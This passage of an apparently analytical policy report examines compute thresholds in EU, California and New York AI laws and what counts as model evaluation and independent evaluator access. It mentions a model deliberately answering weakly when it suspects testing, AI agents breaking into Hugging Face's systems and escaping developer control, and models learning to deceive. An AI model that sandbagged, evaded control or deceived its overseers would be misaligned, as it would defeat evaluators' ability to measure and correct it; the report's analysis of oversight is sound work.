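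The Act's text is less clear than the guidelines. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. One recital suggests that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data in a certain way. Even the small version of ESM3 has that many parameters. The next recital gives examples involving text, audio, images and video. The guidelines exclude models trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", a description that seems closer to ESM3.

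Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, so legislators evidently had models like ESM3 in mind. But the Commission can apply the annex only to models that are already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues think it could interpret "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it, preferably while revising the guidelines. This would be the fastest remedy, but it would invite a legal challenge because ESM3 arguably matches the most advanced general-purpose models only in work on proteins.

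They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII even if it is not general-purpose. That would take longer but looks like the better solution. Few people would call a protein model "general-purpose", and stretching the term to include it would make it harder to predict whether any other specialised model is covered. The danger comes from what ESM3 can do in one field, so a rule about that field would describe the danger more accurately.

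### Capable models below the threshold

ESM3 was always an odd fit for a threshold based on general ability, but compute is also becoming a worse guide to the ability of ordinary language models, which is a more serious problem. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Some of the models below that line advanced the frontier of capability.

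The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes recent capability gains more to better algorithms than to larger training runs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations for any one model, even if nobody restricted its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go to experiments that are not counted in any single model's total.

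More efficient algorithms can quickly undermine a fixed threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a dangerous capability that takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations to reach today would take 6 × 10^25 in one year, which is below the American threshold. In three years it would take about 6.7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well, even though the capability would be just as dangerous.

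In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI assumed better models would come from larger initial training runs (pretraining), just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 later used less compute for pretraining than the model before it, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

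Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning does not by itself take a model out of scope, because the EU and the American states count later training. A model that gets better answers by reasoning for longer is harder to cover, because no training threshold includes the compute used after release, when someone uses the model.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a compute threshold of 10^26 alone left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. California's governor describes the incident as an attack in which developers lost control of an AI model.

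Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would apply only to developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. A university that trained a large model would therefore stay out of scope. The government would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with a measure of capability.

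McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do. The disclosure also advertises that efficiency, so it is not entirely against the company's interests. Still, the disclosure is strong evidence about the threshold, because only a developer knows how much compute it used, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have good reason to keep quiet.

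### Would another measure work better?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their work using pretraining loss, a measure closer to capability that shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for research and forecasting but objects to basing a limit on it because it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

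The published figures support this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model had a loss of 0.902, which suggests that GPT-4.5 is stronger, since lower loss is better. But on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, as 机器之心 reports. A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

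Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model score badly on capability tests would hurt the developer more, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the results. A limit on loss might also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

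Capability tests come too late to replace compute thresholds entirely, because a regulator that waits for the results cannot impose duties on the developer during training. It seems best to use compute as an early trigger for testing, with a threshold low enough to include efficient models, and let the results determine which duties follow. Article 51 already allows something like this, since it classifies models by their high-impact capabilities and uses the compute threshold only to presume that a model has them.

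### "Frontier model" in California

California relies more heavily on compute. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold is part of the definition, so a provider cannot rebut it, and the statute gives officials no power to designate a smaller model. This makes the threshold clearer than the EU's, but it leaves no way to make an exception for a model that the threshold misclassifies.

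*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, explains that a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release, so developers have to keep a running total.

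It is less clear how the threshold applies when someone else does the later training. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to fine-tune it. The combined total is over the threshold, but it would be odd to say that the start-up had trained a frontier model when its fine-tuning took only a twenty-thousandth as many operations as the original training. The EU's one-third rule has faults, but it settles this case.

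A company that has trained even one frontier model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is also a "large" one and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can therefore be covered as a company even if most of its models are not. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to report safety incidents apply only to frontier models, so a model efficient enough to stay below the threshold avoids them.

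*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) recognises in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The California Legislature did not foresee that frontier models might also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but these forecasts don't show how many capable models will stay below it.

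### Counting deaths and dollars

Compute decides which models SB 53 covers. To define which harms its developers must plan for, legislators used a different kind of number. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

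- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyber-attack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder, assault or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it concerned "critical harm" to at least 100 people, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amendment she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's.

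| | California, SB 53 | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, property | At least $1 billion, money or property | More than $1 billion, property |
| Compute for a frontier model | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs, or distillation costing over $5 million | More than 10^26 |
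| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Superseded | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

One advantage of the original New York text over the amended one was that it included models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, has only the 10^26 test. The amendment made New York's definition consistent with California's, but it removed a rule aimed directly at capable models trained with little compute.

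Small differences in wording change which incidents a threshold covers. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an account of SB 53 in the newspaper La Nación, puts the threshold at 50 or more victims. The statute requires at least 51, so an incident with exactly 50 victims would meet the newspaper's threshold but not the statute's.

### What the numbers leave open

These thresholds are easier to apply after an incident than before one. If a model helps someone release a chemical weapon that kills 60 people, the death toll clearly meets the threshold. But developers have to apply the definition before any incident, when the answer depends on several words in it that aren't defined by numbers.

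The statute gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping cause an attack that kills 1,000 people, the outcome would easily be large enough, but it would be unclear whether the risk was material. An incident that kills 40 people is too small to count as a catastrophic risk at any probability, even though a 1 in 10 chance of it each year means 4 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.1 in the first case. The AI Act's definition of risk combines probability with severity, whereas the American definition puts a number on severity and leaves probability to judgement.

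Whether a risk is "foreseeable" depends on who assesses it and how thoroughly. A developer that has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons can foresee more than one that has not, so a standard based strictly on what the developer knew would favor developers that know less. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. With new capabilities, however, only a few companies may be in that position, and they may all have skipped the same test.

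The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. According to Mondaq, New York's definition excludes risks from information that is otherwise publicly available. This exclusion is easy to apply to a model that repeats a textbook paragraph, but harder to apply to one that collects many public facts, corrects the mistakes and explains them to someone who could not have done so alone.

The interpretation of "single incident" can alone determine whether harm meets the threshold. If an AI model attacks 300 companies and does $5 million of damage to property at each, the total is $1.5 billion. That is over the threshold if the attacks count as one campaign, but far below it if each break-in counts separately. The phrase also excludes harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot that contributed to one death a week for two years would be involved in more than 100 deaths without ever causing a catastrophic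 incident.

New York's definition of catastrophic risk may also be circular. Mondaq describes the third type of conduct as evading control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the statute includes those words in the definition, a developer can't apply it without already knowing what counts as a catastrophic risk.

Both laws use another term, "critical safety incident", to decide what developers must report. In California this includes a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A model could escape its test environment and break into another company's computers without injuring anyone, and so fall outside this part of the definition. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies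 to seek advice on adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Amending this definition alone might not bring such incidents into scope, because they must still involve a model above the compute threshold.

The experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals, so SB 53's existing definitions apply. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports.

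Federal law could still displace both statutes. A presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot override them as an act of Congress can. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to limit when the government may block a model. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term. The judge would have to decide what is foreseeable before the harm occurred, probably within days and with experts on both sides, whereas under the state laws a developer first judges this in its own risk assessment.

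## Defining evaluation

Compute thresholds work best as a trigger for testing, but someone must then define which tests count. Such testing is usually called "evaluation". Standards bodies, legislators and AI companies use the word for several different activities, so a company can truthfully report that it has evaluated its product without having done what the regulator expected.

### Five activities with one name

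Suppose a company announces that it has evaluated an AI system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It may have done any of these things:

| Activity | What the company did | Result | Where the term appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Measured what the underlying model can do or tends to do | A score or a description | AI Act, the Code |
| Risk evaluation | Compared an estimated risk with the level of risk it accepts | Acceptable or not | ISO/IEC Guide 51, prEN 18228 |
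| Quality evaluation | Judged the software on qualities such as reliability and ease of use | A rating | ISO/IEC standards on software quality |
| Conformity assessment | Checked the system against specified requirements | Pass or fail | AI Act |
| Performance evaluation | Reviewed how well its own management system works | A list of improvements | EN 18286 |

A good result in one kind of evaluation does not guarantee a good result in another. If tests show that the hospital system ranks 94 patients in 100 correctly, the company has measured its performance. The company must still decide whether it is acceptable for some of the other six to wait too long, which cannot be determined by testing. Even if the errors are acceptable, the system could fail a conformity assessment because the company kept no logs.

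JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, mostly separates measurement from judgement. In iTeh's sample of the draft, "Risk evaluation" and "Testing" are separate clauses, and later parts deal with judging the risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions. But the draft also defines testing as a "set of activities conducted to facilitate discovery and evaluation of properties of test items", where "evaluation" means finding out what something is like. A note under "real-world conditions testing" mixes the two senses by bringing the acceptability of the remaining risk into the definition of a kind of test.

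The object of a conformity assessment can be almost anything. CEN's sample of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines it as whatever the specified requirements apply to, and its examples include a process, a person and a claim. A company could therefore pass an assessment of its staff training without anyone running its model.

### Testing, auditing and related terms

To see how the related terms differ, suppose a pharmacy requires that at most 1 in 1,000 of its chatbot's answers recommend a dangerous dose.

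**Testing** is the broadest of these terms. The developer might ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about doses and record the answers. Under prEN 18228, a test item can also be a document, so checking the user guide for mistakes is testing too.

**Red teaming**, which overlaps with what the AI Act calls adversarial testing, means trying to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The testers might pretend to be doctors or hide an instruction in an uploaded prescription. If they get one dangerous answer, they know that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen to ordinary customers, because they chose their questions to cause it. A random sample of customers' questions, on the other hand, can miss a failure that only an attacker would find.

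Both European drafts define **verification** as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". If the requirement is that a chatbot give a dangerous answer less than once in 1,000 times on average, even 1,000 safe answers would be weak evidence that it has been met. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times on average would still answer 1,000 random questions safely about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). The developer would need about 3,000 random questions without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the chatbot meets the requirement.

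**Validation** also checks the requirements themselves. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as "verification where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". If the pharmacy based its requirement on adult doses but parents also ask about their children, the chatbot could pass verification and fail validation. Machine-learning engineers use the word for checking a model on data set aside during development. A note in the draft says the two uses are not directly related.

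**An audit** is a "systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively" against set criteria. The pharmacy's auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and recorded the failures, without using the chatbot. According to the notes, an audit can be internal and the organisation can conduct it itself, so a company that advertises an "independent audit" may mean that one of its departments checked another.

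A note in the draft of EN 18286 lists consultation with people the system may affect, or with organisations that represent them, among the ways to verify how a provider has handled risks to fundamental rights. The note cites an earlier version of prEN 18228, but the definition of verification in the May 2026 version does not include consultation. A provider that reads only the newer version might reasonably conclude that a statistical test is enough.

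American agencies often group the terms together as "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* treats the four as a single phase in an AI system's life, between building the model and deploying it. Experts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Commission helped to write it. Treating the four as one phase works for describing how engineers organise their work, but would be ambiguous in a legal duty, because a company that had only tested its system could claim to have completed the phase.

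The glossary also defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. It says this does not necessarily mean making intellectual property openly available. A company could therefore show trade secrets to an assessor in confidence, though the glossary does not specify how much the assessor may then publish.

### What the AI Act and the Code require

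Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises one of them as performing model evaluations to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 requires standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing.

"Evaluation" here means measurement, since the same article makes assessing and mitigating systemic risks a separate duty. A provider that has tested its model well must still work out what the results mean for people outside the company. The article does not specify how hard the provider must try to bring out dangerous abilities, or who should do the testing. A recital mentions both internal and independent external testing, and emphasizes testing before a model first goes on the market.

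*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, uses "model evaluations" to mean "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks of models" throughout a model's life. The methods include sets of questions, practical tasks, red teaming and studies of how much a model improves people's performance. Providers must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

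The Code asks for scientific rigour in three respects: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test, such as a software crash that makes the model fail a programming task. It is externally valid if it carries over to real use, and reproducible if someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result.

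#### Elicitation

A test can make a model look weak if the tester puts little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the chance of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their effort must match what potential misusers could do and how the provider expects customers to use the model. Elicitation methods include better prompts, further training, tools, and more computing time for each answer.

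The comparison with likely attackers helps define "enough effort". If anyone can download a model, criminals can train it further and remove its safeguards, so the provider should test what happens when they do. A provider that offers the model only through a monitored online service has a better argument for skipping this test, at least if nobody steals the model.

Elicitation also makes it harder to separate models from systems. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, a model connected to tools is a system. The duty in Article 55 concerns the model, but an evaluator may have to build a system around it to find out what it can do.

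Signatories to the Code recognise that appropriate measures will often require state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A simple test might be enough for a model that cannot complete even the easiest steps of a cyber-attack, but it would be much less convincing for a model that completes half of the steps.

#### External evaluators

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

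Both exceptions give the provider a lot of discretion. The provider will usually be the first to judge that a new model is comparably safe, and it may miss a difference that an outside evaluator might have found. An evaluator may also be "unavailable" because it refused the provider's terms. If a provider allowed a week for the work and demanded a veto over the report, a regulator should not accept its failure to find an evaluator as evidence that it made reasonable efforts.

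Evaluators must also receive adequate access, and the examples are quite technical:

- activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes an input
- gradients, which show how small changes to the model would change its output
- logits, the scores it gives to possible next words or parts of words
- chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering
- the version of the model with the fewest safety measures

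The last item matters because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. If the public version declines every question about explosives, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked on those questions, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it.

### One question, three answers

The choice of method can matter a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. A provider wants to know whether its model is as good as human experts at solving problems in experimental biology, because such a model could help someone develop a weapon. The experts solve 60 of the 100 problems in a public benchmark, with one attempt at each.

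The provider first runs the benchmark once, without tools, and the model solves 40 of the 100 problems. With this number of problems, chance alone could move the result by about 10 points in either direction. The provider concludes that the model is clearly worse than the experts.

A second team at the company trains the model to use specialist software and allows ten attempts at each problem. The model now solves 78 problems at least once. Repeated attempts can greatly raise a score. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten.

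Whether 78 is the right figure depends on the attacker. One who can easily check each answer needs only one success in ten attempts. The extra attempts add little for an attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the team also reports that the model solves 52 problems on an average single attempt. The experts' 60 was also for single attempts, so the model looks better than the experts when it gets ten attempts and slightly worse when it gets one.

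The provider then gives an outside team the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning and training data. The team finds 15 of the benchmark problems in the training data, with answers. The model may have memorised them, which suggests that the earlier scores were too high. The team also finds cases where the model wrote that it was probably being tested and then gave a deliberately weak answer, which suggests that the scores were too low.

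To find out which matters more, the team writes 50 new problems and disguises them as ordinary work. The model solves 33 of them, or 66%, on the first attempt. With so few problems, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the team concludes that the model is roughly as good as an expert, assuming the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. If the model had solved only 15, the conclusion would have been more reassuring than after the second test, so deeper access does not always make a model look more dangerous.

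The table shows which definitions each piece of work meets.

| Definition | Benchmark run once | Tuned model, ten attempts | Outside team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (prEN 18228) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, in the Code's broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State-of-the-art elicitation | No | Probably | Probably, with enough time and computing power |
| Independent external evaluation | No | No | Yes, if the team is qualified |
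| Verification | Only if a requirement sets a score | Only if a requirement sets a score | Only if a requirement sets a score |
| Audit | No | No | Only if it gathers evidence against set criteria |
| Risk evaluation | No | No | No |

All three count as "evaluations", so a provider that ran only the first could truthfully say it had done an evaluation. But they are not risk evaluations, because nobody has yet decided whether an expert-level model is acceptable.

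Tools made a similar difference in a real case. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, but beat them in some instances when it had bioinformatics tools. The choice of tasks also mattered. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level, so someone summarizing the results could call it competent or weak depending on which figure they used.

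### The terms of access in 2026

The Code's access examples mostly concern the model. By late 2026 developers and evaluators were arguing about access to the company too, including its staff, records and mistakes. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic made a similar commitment. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because of the "or", a company could meet the pledge by using an auditor who checks its paperwork without testing a model, or an evaluator who tests a model without checking whether the company keeps its promises.

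Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares four of these arrangements. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models, SecureBio works on biological threats, and Apollo Research and Transluce study how models behave.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
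| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, records and staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Selected models, evaluations and results, for six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

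Organisations also differ in what they evaluate. METR is examining a company's risks and conduct, Apollo is examining models, and Transluce is examining evaluations themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A good result would mean that the tests are sound, whether or not the models pass them.

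#### Who evaluates

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It accepts that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist expertise.

Anthropic's condition is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Financial independence is easier to check than independent judgement, and a developer that chooses its own evaluator could prefer a lenient one. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts have raised this concern about both companies. *Position Statement*, by the European think tank interface, proposes that the AI Office accredit evaluators. Developers would then choose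 from a list they had not written.

Competitors and governments can evaluate models too. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each was independent of the company it tested, but as a competitor it had a stake in the results. AISI, the British government's evaluator, argues that state bodies can test models using national security information that other evaluators lack.

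Goodfire, the fourth company in OpenAI's programme, is a borderline case of external evaluation. It will study the inside of OpenAI's models during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. A definition based only on whether the evaluator is a separate company would count its work as external, while one based on whom the findings serve might not.

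#### With what access

"Employee-like access" is a vague term, because employees differ in what they can see. METR's six people at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic says some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to have deep access to the rest and to publish their evidence and conclusions, so that the public can learn about risks without seeing everything.

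METR thinks evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, quotes this standard in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It is a better definition than "employee-like" because it specifies which employee to compare the evaluator with. An evaluator looking for deception in training would get the same access as OpenAI's own deception researchers, and could show which access was missing.

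OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access. In its first assessment there, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote is narrower than what METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. That seems right, since evaluators cannot request a document they don't know exists.

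OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The first point is fair, but Altman had already chosen a standard in September, and the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilots do not meet it. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

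OpenAI could probably give an evaluator everything on the Code's list of examples without meeting Altman's promise, because activations and chains of thought are evidence about a model and do not show whether managers ignored a warning.

#### At what stage, and with how much effort

The AI Act's emphasis on testing before release made more sense when developers did little with a model until they sold it. Now they use their most capable models internally, where a model that behaves badly can do damage before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI's pilots also cover training and internal use. Later training may change a model evaluated this early, so part of the evaluation may need repeating.

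How long evaluators need is also in dispute. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site, or 18 working days between them, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Apollo's team of six will have four months, or roughly 500 working days. Both projects are "independent assessments", but finding no problems would mean much more after the second.

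Time alone does not measure the effort put into an evaluation, because a large team can waste four months on easy questions, while one person with the right records might find a serious problem in a day. A regulator could ask evaluators to show that more attempts, tools or training had stopped producing better results, which is harder to fake than a number of days. A developer can reasonably object that such a search could go on indefinitely, so the rule would need an upper limit, perhaps based on what a well-funded attacker could spend.

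#### Who may publish

Developers worry that a report could reveal trade secrets. But one person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the same information may be important for judging a model's risks. For example, the training method that gives a company its main advantage over its rivals could also be the reason its model learned to deceive.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Those at the third, including METR, have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the second. Anthropic can require redactions at the upper two levels, but evaluators can publicly question those redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) carries a headline saying that the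 company will not be able to silence its evaluators. This fits METR's terms, but SecureBio is at the first level and needs approval to publish.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since employees can be mistaken, but it also lets the company hold back testimony that nobody can check another way. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

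*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker for findings about how a company makes decisions, because attackers could not exploit them.

Evaluators can make redactions less damaging by describing them. In its report on the four developers, METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about the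 non-public material, but they know where they are doing so.

### What a usable definition must specify

Drafters can write a clear definition without settling all these disputes, but they have to specify six things, because changing any one of them could change the result or what it can be used for. The last column continues the biology example.

| Element | What the drafter must specify | Possible wording |
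|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, system, test or company under examination, and which version | The model before release, with and without its safeguards |
| Question | What the evaluator is trying to find out | Whether it can do biological work that normally needs an expert |
| Method | How the evaluator gathers evidence | Unpublished problems, red teaming and a comparison with human experts |
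| Effort | How hard the evaluator tries, and with what tools | Until more attempts, tools and training stop improving the result, up to a set budget |
| Evaluator | Who does the work, how independent they are and what they can see | A qualified team with no equity in the provider, with access to the model's reasoning and training data |
| Decision served | What somebody will decide with the result | Whether to release the model, and with which safeguards |

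A definition in a technical standard must not contain requirements, so some of this has to go elsewhere. The drafter could define "model evaluation" by what is evaluated, the question it answers and its purpose, and put the requirements for effort, independence and access in numbered clauses. A publication requirement needs its own clause, because the term also covers evaluations that are kept secret.

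The decision an evaluation informs is the element drafters can most easily forget, and it determines how demanding the other elements should be. A developer that tests a model every week to check that training is on course can use a cheap benchmark and its own staff. If it used the same test to decide whether the model is safe to release, a wrong result could lead to deaths.

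## Leaving the provider to fill in a term

JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, defines "acceptable risk" in general terms and requires each provider to write its own criteria for applying the definition. For example, if an evaluation shows that a hiring tool wrongly rejects more older applicants than younger ones, the provider decides how big a difference is acceptable.

This is stricter than ordinary open wording, such as a rule to drive at a "reasonable speed", which doesn't require drivers to write down a number before setting off. A provider that follows prEN 18228 has to write down something like a limit in advance, and an auditor can then check whether the provider kept to it.

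### What Article 9 leaves open

Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must take precautions so that the residual risk (the risk that remains) "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who judges it. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot eliminate, where appropriate, and inform the deployers (the companies that will use the system). It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to providers and deployers because its criteria are often abstract.

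Legislators considered wording that would have narrowed the provider's choice. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the versions then under negotiation. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". Parliament wanted them to weigh precautions against the system's benefits, involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and reach a level of risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final article contains Parliament's phrase "technically feasible", but it does not require the provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable to be reasonable, and it mentions neither the system's benefits nor outside stakeholders. An authority that doubts a provider's judgement therefore has less to check it against.

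### The definition and the steps

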